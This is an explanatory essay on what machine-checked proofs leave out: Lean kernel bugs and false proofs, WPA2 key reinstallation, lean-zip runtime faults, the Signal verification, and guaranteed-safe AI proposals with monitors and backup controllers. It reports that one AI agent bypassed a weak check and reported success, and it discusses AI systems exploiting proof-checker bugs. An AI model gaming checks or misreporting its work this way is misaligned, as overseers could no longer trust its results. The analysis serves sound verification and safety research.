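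On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. The disproof had stood for three days, and its conclusion was so surprising that people were bound to examine it. A false proof that software is secure would probably attract much less scrutiny.

Some people suggested restricting the programs that Lean users can run while building a proof, since only those programs could reach the bug. De Moura rejected this because an attacker can also write compiled proof files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject bad input by itself, whatever produced it.

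### Whether a second checker helps

Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, argued two days after the fix that independent checkers are not worth the resources they use. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case where one had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Storing complete proof terms so other programs can recheck them uses a lot of memory. He compared it to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't work either.

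De Moura's report of 1 August contains evidence on the other side. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. They found more programming mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. Lean's August release notes (2026) describe six resulting fixes: three for soundness bugs, one for a possible soundness bug, and two for mistakes with no known effect on soundness. One of the soundness bugs could defeat comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs, unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

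This doesn't quite contradict Paulson. The searchers found the bugs by examining Lean's kernel, so these were not cases where nanoda rejected a proof that someone had trusted. But nanoda would have rejected the proof if anyone had used one of these bugs against a user who ran both checkers. We also can't infer much from the result about attacks that target both checkers, as the Collatz disproof did.

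A second checker helps less if its authors copied the first. In July, an independent kernel called lean4lean had the same bug as the official one, a common-cause failure that occurred because its treatment of inductive types was a direct translation of the official code.

Paulson would rather make the kernel smaller. Isabelle constructs inductive types and recursive functions from a few basic axioms. This happens outside the kernel, so an error there cannot create a contradiction. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, and the July bug was in those rules. Paulson accepts that his approach is laborious for developers and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Lean's developers have since begun to simplify the rules that a kernel must implement.

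A sound kernel can't protect a user who chooses to trust something outside it. In September Marc Ilunga of the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The false proof was a few lines long and used an option that lets Lean run compiled code and accept the answer as an axiom, a statement taken as true without proof. For one unusual operation on text, the compiled code gave a different answer from Lean's logical definition, and the proof used this mismatch to derive a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and anyone who asked Lean to list the axioms behind the theorem would have seen the extra one.

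### Kernels with proofs of their own

In October Lean's developers released a version that can recheck a proof with four additional kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, and the new con-leche and con-ron. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche as the first Lean kernel that is both written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude models wrote the program and the proof, closely supervised by Lean developer Joachim Breitner.

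Breitner had first adapted nanoda to justify each step in a simpler logical system based on set theory, as he recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026). This would have shown that a particular proof was good, but nothing about the checker in general. The program handled a large part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, but the extra work made it too slow. With con-leche, the proof is about the checker, so it only has to be done once. On Mathlib, con-leche needs about 30% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel.

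The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that there are sets for which all of it is true. False cannot be true in any model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False. This rules out the kind of programming mistakes people found in July and August, but the proof relies on three assumptions.

The first assumption is that the set theory is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so any such proof has to assume something from outside. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) notes that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory remains consistent with the addition of infinitely many "strongly inaccessible" cardinals, which are extremely large infinities. Most mathematicians would worry about this assumption less than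 the others.

The second assumption is that the official Lean kernel was right to accept the proof about con-leche. This is partly circular, since doubts about the official kernel were the reason for writing con-leche. But a bug in the official kernel would matter only if this particular proof had triggered it, and anyone can check the same proof with nanoda.

Finally, con-leche relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, the software that turns its code into a working program and supports it while it runs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved with a tool called Aeneas that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Con-ron shares con-leche's first two assumptions, but it depends on Rust's compiler and runtime instead of Lean's, and on Aeneas having represented the Rust code correctly. A bug in one compiler is unlikely to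 appear in the other, so running both kernels protects a user well against compiler bugs.

In August, the proof for lean4lean did not yet cover inductive types, and de Moura thinks completing that part would have exposed the bug. The proof was still unfinished in October.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the kernels nanoda, lean4lean and the latest version of con-leche all accepted it, and that a replay of all 175,187 modules through the official kernel produced no rejections. Con-leche checked the exported proof, which was about 62 gigabytes, in just over three minutes on 64 threads. The slightly older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because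 they did not support one type of definition in it, a limitation that is inconvenient for users but doesn't make either kernel unsound.

### Why past error rates no longer predict δ

Breitner says that checking proofs with several kernels worked well for many years and that people found very few bugs that affected soundness. This record is weak evidence for estimating δ, the chance that the checker's soundness fails, because it comes almost entirely from people who were trying to write correct proofs. They would have found a bug only by accident, and an accidental error rarely has the exact form needed to get past a type checker.

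Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that a kernel contains a bug that a capable search could find. If an honest proof triggers such a bug one time in a million, the chance that the kernel wrongly accepts it is:

0.2 × 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10⁻⁷

Now suppose that whoever produces the proof is willing to use a bug, and has an AI system that finds one 90% of the time if it exists. The chance becomes:

0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

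The kernel is the same in both cases, but δ is 900,000 times higher. No number of honest proofs could have revealed this, just as more test runs at Sizewell B could not reveal failures in situations the simulator never generated.

Searching also reduces the value of a second checker. Suppose nanoda has the same 1 in 5 chance of a bug, independently of Lean's kernel. If failures on honest proofs are independent too, adding nanoda cuts δ for those proofs by a factor of 5 million, because one proof would have to trigger two rare errors by chance. But an attacker can design a single proof to exploit unrelated bugs in both checkers, as Lean's notes on the July fix (2026) warn. The chance that both kernels have a bug is 4%, so if the attacker can combine the bugs 90% of the time, δ falls from 18% to 3.6%. That is only a factor of 5, though still a worthwhile improvement.

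An AI system told to prove a difficult theorem might instead look for a bug in the proof checker. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try this in Lean without being asked, and he regards the published examples as publicity stunts. Lean's official guidance nevertheless tells users to treat any unreviewed AI-generated proof as malicious, meaning built to mislead, rather than as honest but possibly mistaken.

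Defenders can run the same searches, and every bug they fix lowers the 1 in 5 figure. A long search that finds nothing is also much better evidence of soundness than a record of honest use. But that evidence applies only to attackers no more capable than the searcher, so the estimate goes out of date when stronger models appear. The proof of con-leche's consistency holds against any attacker, provided its assumptions are true.

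### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even if many kernels accept a proof, this shows only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. A person still has to judge whether the statement means what readers think it does. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four things to check before believing that Lean has confirmed a result: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only the accepted axioms, and whether an independent kernel also accepts the proof.

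The first question can be hard even for a short statement. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are natural numbers and n is 3 or more. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement with a sound checker. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the author had required a to be less than zero, no natural number would qualify. The theorem would then be trivially true because it applied to nothing, and every kernel would accept its proof.

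The definitions behind a statement in recent mathematics can be very long. The company Axiom has used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand the statement, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. This is sensible, because a wrong definition would probably have made such a precise list false. It works less well for a claim that a system is safe, because an error in the definitions could easily make that claim weaker and easier to prove.

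Sometimes the formal statement is not the paper's main result. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary. Although OpenAI never said that the code covered more, a reader who saw the paper and the code together could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

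Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website used Buzzard's questions to check its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved, and more kernels would not have found any of them. Two files also no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean.

The comparator tool reduces how much people have to read. Someone writes the intended statement in a short separate file, and comparator checks that the long proof establishes exactly that statement and uses no unauthorised axioms. The documentation on Lean's package site lists the tool's assumptions, including a correct kernel and a working sandbox to contain the untrusted code. If the user also runs nanoda, a second kernel, only one of the two kernels has to be correct. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement was Mathlib's two-line definition,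 which people had written and reviewed before the proof existed.

### When the prose and the formal proof differ

Mathematicians usually read a proof in prose and take the Lean version as confirmation that it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that this can be a mistake even if the theorem is correct. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra a prose proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The prose used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the right one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which confirmed the theorem but not the argument in the prose.

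This happens because the usual test of success is whether Lean accepts the translated proof. An AI system that keeps revising its translation until it passes may repair an error or switch to another method. The test does not compare the result with the original proof.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. The first is in a lemma, an intermediate result, that limits the size of a function and its derivatives. To control the first m derivatives of the output, the prose version needs m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean version needs m + 5. The Lean lemma is therefore weaker, though still strong enough for the theorem. The second is that the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, by a different method.

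Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. They say that OpenAI's prose proof needs the same review as any other paper, but not that it is wrong.

They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can solve in every case. That result is about all possible texts, so people can still compare a particular lemma with its translation. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra about each of the two passages, it described the difference in about three minutes, but confirming the details by hand took much longer.

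Whether such a difference matters depends on what people use the proof for. Someone who needs only the final theorem can ignore the prose and rely on the formal statement. But an engineer who used the paper's m + 4 bound in a safety argument would be relying on a result that the Lean lemma does not establish.

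## Wi-Fi, lean-zip and Signal: what a security proof leaves out

A system can be open to attack even when its security proof is correct and readers understand exactly what the proof states. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven broke WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. Other researchers had proved in 2005 that an important part of WPA2 was secure, and the attack did not contradict their proof.

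### Two proofs with a gap between them

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, called the four-way handshake. Each side confirms that the other knows the network's password, and they agree on a fresh key. The phone then installs the key, meaning it starts using it to encrypt data. In the talk *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef (2017) told the industry group responsible for Wi-Fi that the handshake had gone more than a decade without a successful attack, and that the 2005 proof showed that the key stays secret. In another talk, Vanhoef noted that the encryption method had its own proof.

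That method hides each packet of data with a stream of random-looking numbers, which the phone computes from the key and the packet's number. It is safe only if no packet number occurs twice with the same key. If someone hides the digits 3 and 5 by adding the same secret number, 4, to both, an eavesdropper sees 7 and 9 and learns that the digits differ by 2. An eavesdropper who can guess one digit then knows the other.

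WPA2 let a phone install the same key more than once, resetting the packet number each time. An attacker within radio range could trigger a reinstallation and then decrypt some of the traffic. The attacker never learned the key, so the 2005 theorem about the handshake was still true, but its proof did not model when or how often a device installs the key. The proof about encryption assumed that packet numbers never repeat, and nobody had shown that the handshake ensured this.

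A year later, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) reported in *Release the Kraken* that the obvious repair, stopping devices from reinstalling a key, was harder than expected. An attacker could still combine two kinds of message to make a device reinstall the group key, which protects messages sent to every device on a network. Some products also had flaws of their own. Vanhoef and Piessens recommended a formal model of the standard.

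In 2020, researchers published a formal analysis of WPA2 that let the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers. Models of this type usually treat encryption as perfect, so repeats do no harm in them. Without the countermeasures, the new model reproduced the reinstallation attacks. This was essential, because a model in which a known attack cannot happen is no use for testing a repair. With certain countermeasures in place, the researchers proved that the device and group keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides. The proof applies to the protocol, not to the software in any particular phone.

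### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The WPA2 proofs covered a design on paper. Proofs about working code leave out less, but *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three distributed systems with such proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system is a set of programs that cooperate across several computers, for example to keep copies of the same data. Some of the bugs could crash servers.

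Jones (2017) sent a mailing list for safety engineers the summary of *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. The summary attributes the bugs found in these systems to violations of a wide range of assumptions, and adds that some of the bugs invalidated the guarantees. Faria replied that the summary might mislead by itself, and quoted another finding, that the bugs were in the specifications, in auxiliary tools, and in the "shim layer", the unproved code that connects a verified program to everything else. Fonseca and colleagues had searched the verified protocols for more than eight months and found no bugs in them.

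A specification can be wrong simply because it omits something. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, gives the example of leaving out whether a request may take effect more than once. Suppose a customer's app sends a payment order to a bank, the reply gets lost, and the app sends the order again. If the specification requires only that the bank carry out every order it receives, a system that pays twice meets it.

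Three systems are too few to give a general bug rate, but the location of their bugs can help in estimating δ, the chance that a background assumption fails. It suggests looking first at the places where proved code meets unproved code.

### A compression program with a perfect core

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the bug behind the false Collatz disproof, tested a program called lean-zip. Ten AI agents had written it and proved it correct in Lean. Its main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte gives back the original data. A program that never changed the data would also satisfy this theorem, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format.

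In the test described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that Anthropic's Claude would not stop searching on the assumption that the code was perfect, and asked Claude to find faults. Claude relied mainly on fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any make it misbehave. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program more than 105 million times.

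Fuzzing found no memory errors in the verified code. The calculation used for Sizewell B would then give 99% confidence that such errors occur in fewer than about 1 in 23 million runs. However, that confidence applies only to inputs like the ones the fuzzers produced, and an attacker can choose others.

Claude found a fault in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. A 64-bit processor can count only up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 before it starts again from zero. If a malicious file's stated size was 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum came to 23. The program could then copy far more than 23 bytes into that space and overwrite other parts of memory. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to then. It was outside the proof kernel, and the theorem about lean-zip was still true, but the theorem assumed a working runtime.

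The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, and the agents had proved nothing about that part. A 156-byte archive could list the size of its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory. The ordinary unzip program avoids this by comparing the listed size with the size of the archive itself.

Some readers complained that the post's title was unfair, since the proved code had no bugs. That distinction matters to a developer, who can repair both faults without touching the proofs, but much less to someone whose computer an attacker has crashed. Gopinathan points to a similar result for CompCert, a verified compiler for the C programming language. Earlier testers found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages.

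### When AI writes the specification too

The faults in lean-zip were outside the proofs, but faults can also survive in the parts a proof covers. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that AI agents wrote and verified at roughly a twentieth to a fortieth of the usual cost. One component, an encoder for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers, was correct for only one set of parameters. Another derived its keys from values in the wrong order and still passed every check. The specifications were too weak to exclude these mistakes. One agent bypassed a weak check and reported success.

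Proofs are becoming easier to produce, so the specification increasingly limits assurance. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) warns that if an agent writes specifications as well as proofs, passing the checker does not show that the agent proved the intended claim. The paper's system, CryptoProver, therefore starts from a fixed set of top-level requirements and trusted definitions, and the agent writes only what connects them to the code.

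### What Google DeepMind proved about Signal

Google DeepMind had human experts review every specification when it verified part of libsignal, the main implementation of the messaging app Signal's encryption protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. One AI agent helps people write the specifications in Lean, and others write the proofs. Lean's kernel then checks each proof against the approved specification.

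The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. According to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* (2026), about 18,000 of the trusted lines are specifications and definitions, and the other 8,000 describe how a 64-bit ARM processor executes machine code. Five people finished the proof work in four weeks. Someone who reads 200 lines an hour could read the trusted lines in 130 hours but would need about 16 years of full-time work to read the proofs.

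The proofs apply to compiled machine code. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the team linked libsignal to a small command-line program and verified the result, not the whole library. The compiler doesn't have to be trusted, because any mistake it made would be in the code that the proofs cover. However, the proofs do rely on the description of the processor being correct.

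The verified code covers one-to-one chats, including the handshake that starts a conversation and the Triple Ratchet, which switches to a new key for every message. The attacker can control the network and Signal's servers, and may also steal long-term keys or everything one party's program has stored. The table lists the main results.

| Property | Meaning | Attacker's computer | Main condition |
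|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake secrecy | Outsiders cannot learn the key that two people agree on | Quantum | The cryptographic algorithms are perfect |
| Authentication | Messages come from the person they appear to come from | Conventional | The algorithms meet stated assumptions |
| Forward secrecy | A stolen key does not expose earlier messages | Conventional | The algorithms meet stated assumptions |
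| Post-compromise security | Later messages become secret again after a theft | Conventional | The attacker does not interfere with the next key update |

The result about quantum computers comes from a symbolic model, which assumes that nobody can decrypt a message without the key, although an attacker can copy, delay and rearrange encrypted messages. The other results in the table come from a computational model, which is more realistic because the attacker is a program that works on the actual bits and has some small chance of success. The Triple Ratchet should also restore secrecy after a theft by an attacker with a quantum computer, but this is not yet proved. The team showed only that the protocol is no weaker than Signal's older design when the post-quantum part is added.

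Besides the 26,000 lines, the results depend on Lean's kernel, on a processor that behaves as described, and on the basic cryptographic functions, which have specifications but no proofs. The theorems also assume that each person uses one device and already holds the other's genuine identity key. They therefore don't cover a user who accepts an impostor's key at first contact.

The proofs don't cover the code that generates keys as well. If it produced predictable keys, an attacker could guess them and read every message, even though all the theorems would still be true. The proofs also leave out group chats, Signal's servers, and side channels, such as the time or power a computation uses. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* adds that the team did not verify the phone apps directly, and expects the results to carry over only if the apps run the same protocol code unchanged.

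The team found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined. To test the specifications, it put two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and the agents proved both versions insecure. Similarly, in the 2020 analysis of WPA2, removing the countermeasures brought the attacks back. The agents also audited the project and marked about 1% of it for a second look by a person, according to a DeepMind statement quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). Both checks could miss a kind of attack that nobody involved had thought of.

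### The dispute over "provable security"

Cryptographers were arguing about the value of such proofs long before the attack on WPA2. Most of their proofs are reductions, which show that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard, such as factoring large numbers. In 2004 Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, mathematicians known for their work on elliptic-curve cryptography, argued that the term "provable security" is misleading, because the result depends on the problem being hard and on a definition of "break" that may leave out real attacks.

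They also objected that some reductions guarantee very little in practice. Suppose a reduction turns any attack that takes T steps into a way of factoring a number in 2⁶⁰ × T steps. If the best known method of factoring that number takes 2¹¹⁰ steps, the proof rules out only attacks of fewer than 2⁵⁰ steps, which an ordinary computer could complete in days. The scheme might be much stronger, but the proof does not show it.

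Some published proofs were wrong. OAEP, a widely used way of preparing messages for encryption, came with a security proof in 1994. In 2001 Victor Shoup showed that the proof had a gap that specialists had missed for years. Others soon found a valid proof for the most important case, though with a weaker guarantee.

The theoretical computer scientist Oded Goldreich replied to Koblitz and Menezes in 2006 that their criticism rested on philosophical errors and a misunderstanding of research in the field. Jonathan Katz, who later worked on the Signal verification, and Yehuda Lindell give a more practical defence in their textbook. If a scheme has a proof, an attacker has to find either a difference between the definition and the real world or a weakness in the underlying problem. Cryptographers therefore know where to keep looking for weaknesses, and can improve their definitions when someone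 finds a difference.

WPA2 supports both sides. The security definition didn't cover key installation, as Koblitz and Menezes might have predicted, and researchers later extended the model to include it, as Katz and Lindell recommend. But that extension came three years after the attack, and the standard had already been in use for more than a decade. Machine-checked proofs address the complaint about errors, because Lean would have rejected an argument with a gap like the one in the OAEP proof, but they don't help when the definition omits an attack.

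### Reducing what people have to trust

Verifying machine code is one way to shrink the trusted computing base, and the benefit can be estimated by adding up the chances of failure. If each of the 26,000 trusted lines has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a mistake that matters, the chance of at least one such mistake is at most 2.6%. Halving the number of trusted lines would halve this limit, while another million lines of proof about the same code would leave it unchanged.

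Proofs can also replace assumptions about how the parts fit together, the kind of assumption that failed in WPA2. In a separate project to verify libsignal, the Beneficial AI Foundation plans to verify the protocols and the individual functions first, then connect the two in their own stage.

Any assumptions that remain should be public. The Beneficial AI Foundation is verifying a cryptographic library called curve25519-dalek, and the library's documentation has a section called "What You Need to Trust". The list includes Lean's proof checker and Aeneas, the tool that translates the library's code into Lean. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* explains that if the line between what is proved and what is trusted is unclear, people believe more than anyone has established. It mentions a paper by Nadim Kobeissi that calls such false assurance "verification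 theatre". Even when that line is published, users may read an inaccurate account of it. One news site announced that DeepMind had proved the encryption of both Signal and WhatsApp secure, although WhatsApp's software was not part of the work.

Testers can also use a published list of assumptions to decide where to start. Fuzzing the verified core of lean-zip found no memory errors, but the runtime and the archive reader each had a serious fault. The MIT notes recommend testing specifications and fuzzing the interfaces between verified and unverified parts.

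Software changes, so this work has to continue after the first proof. The Signal proofs apply to version 0.105.4 of libsignal, compiled in a particular way. A later version needs new checks, even if most of the old proof can be reused. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes earlier, narrower proofs about part of Signal's code. These run automatically whenever an engineer changes that code, and the engineer gets an error message if the change breaks a property that the proofs rely on.

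Some assumptions will fail anyway, so a good design limits the damage. Signal's handshake combines a conventional algorithm with one meant to resist quantum computers, so the key should stay secret even if one turns out to be weak. Using two algorithms based on different mathematics also gives engineers time to replace one that is broken.

A post-compromise security theorem goes further by covering what happens after a safeguard has failed. It assumes that a thief has copied someone's current keys, and shows that later messages become secret again after the next undisturbed key update. It therefore limits h, the risk once an assumption has failed, for this specific failure. The limit does not apply if the thief keeps access to the phone and copies each new key.

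## Proposals for AI with guaranteed safety

The Signal proofs cover what a program does with messages. Some researchers want similar guarantees about what an AI system does to the physical world. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that mathematical proof is the only sure way to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of methods for bounding the chance of harm. The background assumptions of most such bounds include a mathematical description of the world.

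### Machines that demand a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro start from proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Computer chips would run nothing else, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would need a proof of safety before acting. People would decide on the specification with AI's help. AI could write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. That program can be very short, and one existing checker has 300 lines.

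Tegmark and Omohundro think neural networks are too messy to verify easily. They propose that AI use a network to discover a method, then turn the method into ordinary code, so the code that runs would generally not be a neural network. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, doubts that such code could compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

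The claim that proof is the only path rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every situation the axioms allow has a proof. If a safety property has no proof, the axioms allow some situation in which it fails, and a capable attacker may find it. This is a good reason to want a proof, but the axioms are only a description of the machine. They may allow situations that never occur, or leave out a real attack, as the proofs about WPA2 did.

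### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot give enough assurance, because testers can't try every input and conditions change after release. Their alternative has three parts. A world model predicts the effects of an action, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier certifies how well the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The AI system can remain a black box, since the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

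Suppose an AI system controls the batteries and power stations on a regional grid. European grids run at about 50 hertz (cycles per second), and the frequency falls when people use more electricity than the generators supply. The world model predicts the frequency after each instruction the AI system might give. The specification requires the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The verifier certifies that, according to the model, the chance of the frequency leaving this range within a year is at most one in a million.

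In the formal definition, the model returns a set of probability distributions, so it doesn't have to make just one prediction, and the bound should hold for every distribution in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues would model human behavior the same way. The grid model, for example, could list what customers might do without assigning probabilities to their actions.

There are several ways to build each part, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank them by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

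| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 4: logical rules that use neural networks to recognise human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no numerical guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

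Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. Engineers can mix levels within one system, for example by modelling a power grid's sensors rigorously and its customers more loosely.

### When the world model omits a mechanism

Suppose the grid model treats rooftop solar panels as a steady source of power, but many of them disconnect automatically if the frequency falls to 49.7 hertz. When a power station fails one sunny afternoon, the model predicts a dip to 49.6 hertz and a quick recovery. Instead, these panels disconnect and the frequency falls to 49.2 hertz, so the certificate fails for the real grid even though it was correct for the model.

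Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the chance of such errors in the bound. If the model has at most a probability e of being wrong at each step, a controller that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If the grid controller acts every five minutes and e is one in a million, this probability is 99.97% for a day but about 90% for a year. One option is to certify the controller for a short period and move the grid to a safe mode if nobody renews the certificate. Short periods give engineers regular chances to correct the model. They don't reduce the annual risk by themselves, because 365 daily risks add up to roughly the same total. The formula also requires a value for e, which is hard to justify when the model omits a mechanism nobody has noticed.

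### Keeping several theories of the world

Another answer is to keep several world models and act on whichever plausible one predicts the highest risk. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The others could outvote that member, but the highest risk estimate on the committee can't be lower than that member's, which is the true risk.

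In practice, some theories are more plausible than others. Each begins with a prior probability, which data raise or lower to give a posterior probability. Suppose the grid's engineers consider three theories when the controller proposes an action.

| Theory about the solar panels | Posterior probability | Risk from the action |
|---|---|---|
| All stay connected | 90% | 1 in a million |
| A few disconnect | 9% | 1 in 1,000 |
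| Most disconnect together | 1% | 1 in 5 |

The probability-weighted average risk is about 0.2%. Bengio and colleagues would instead rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. If α is 0.004, all three theories remain and the bound is 20%, but raising α to 0.02 removes the last theory and lowers the bound to 0.1%.

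Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory stays on the list at all times with probability at least 1 − β, provided α is smaller than β times the true theory's prior probability. If that prior is 10%, an α of 0.004 is small enough for 95% confidence. But the engineers don't know which theory is true, so they have to guess how low its prior might be.

Caution can also make a system useless. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game. When α was close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the safeguard did about as well as one that used the average risk.

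The game's 1,024 candidate theories always included the true one. In real life the list may not include it, and a theory that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The engineers no longer have to assume that one particular model is right, but they still have to assume that one of their models is. If nobody has thought of panels that disconnect, even the most pessimistic theory on the list may underestimate the risk.

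Exact posteriors are usually too hard to compute, so Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate them with a neural network. They ask how to make sure the AI system proposing actions has not learned to exploit the network's errors.

### Monitors and backup controllers

A runtime monitor compares observations with the model's predictions while the system is running, and if they disagree, a simpler backup controller takes over. This doesn't require a theory of what the model has left out. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching the system off may be dangerous, for instance in a moving car, so the backup must be able to bring it to a safe state. On a power grid, the backup might disconnect large factories in a fixed order until the frequency recovers.

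In the essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, describes a version called the black-box simplex architecture. Engineers prove that for the next two steps or so the advanced controller will keep the system in a condition from which the backup can recover, so they don't have to prove that the controller is always safe. If a prediction shows that the system would leave that condition, the backup takes over before that happens.

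With the solar panels, the monitor would detect a problem only once they had started to disconnect. By then the backup might be too late to keep the frequency above 49.5 hertz, but it could still prevent a blackout. An error that grows slowly, such as an outdated forecast of demand, would give more warning.

The region from which the backup can recover also comes from a world model. If that model omits the same mechanism, the backup may disconnect too few factories, and both controllers will fail for the same reason. In their example of a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues reduce this danger by giving the backup fewer safety rules and a model with weaker assumptions. The grid's engineers could similarly require a backup that works even if every solar panel disconnects at once, whatever the reason.

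The guarantee is conditional, and the monitor checks one of the conditions. A commenter on Ammann's essay objected that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee, which is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed" but not about monitoring.

### When the specification omits a harm

Now suppose the model is accurate but the specification mentions only frequency. The controller could keep the frequency steady by cutting off power to a town, including people who need it for medical equipment at home. The model predicts this outcome and the verifier certifies it. The monitor raises no alarm because everything happens as predicted.

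Several specifications together would leave fewer gaps than one. Dalrymple and colleagues also offer a general definition of harm, in which an event harms people if it causes an outcome worse than some default and an alternative would have led to a better one. Cutting off the town's electricity would count as harm, because people there normally have it. But someone has to choose the default and rank the outcomes, and Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point.

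Ammann suggests using AI to search for surprising consequences of a specification, so that people can correct it before anyone relies on it. She also suggests requiring proof that only one solution satisfies the specification. The AI system could then only supply that solution or decline, so it could not choose a harmful solution over a harmless one. A grid usually has many acceptable schedules, so engineers would have to add rules until only one remained, and that schedule might still cause a harm they had overlooked.

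### When the verifier is unsound

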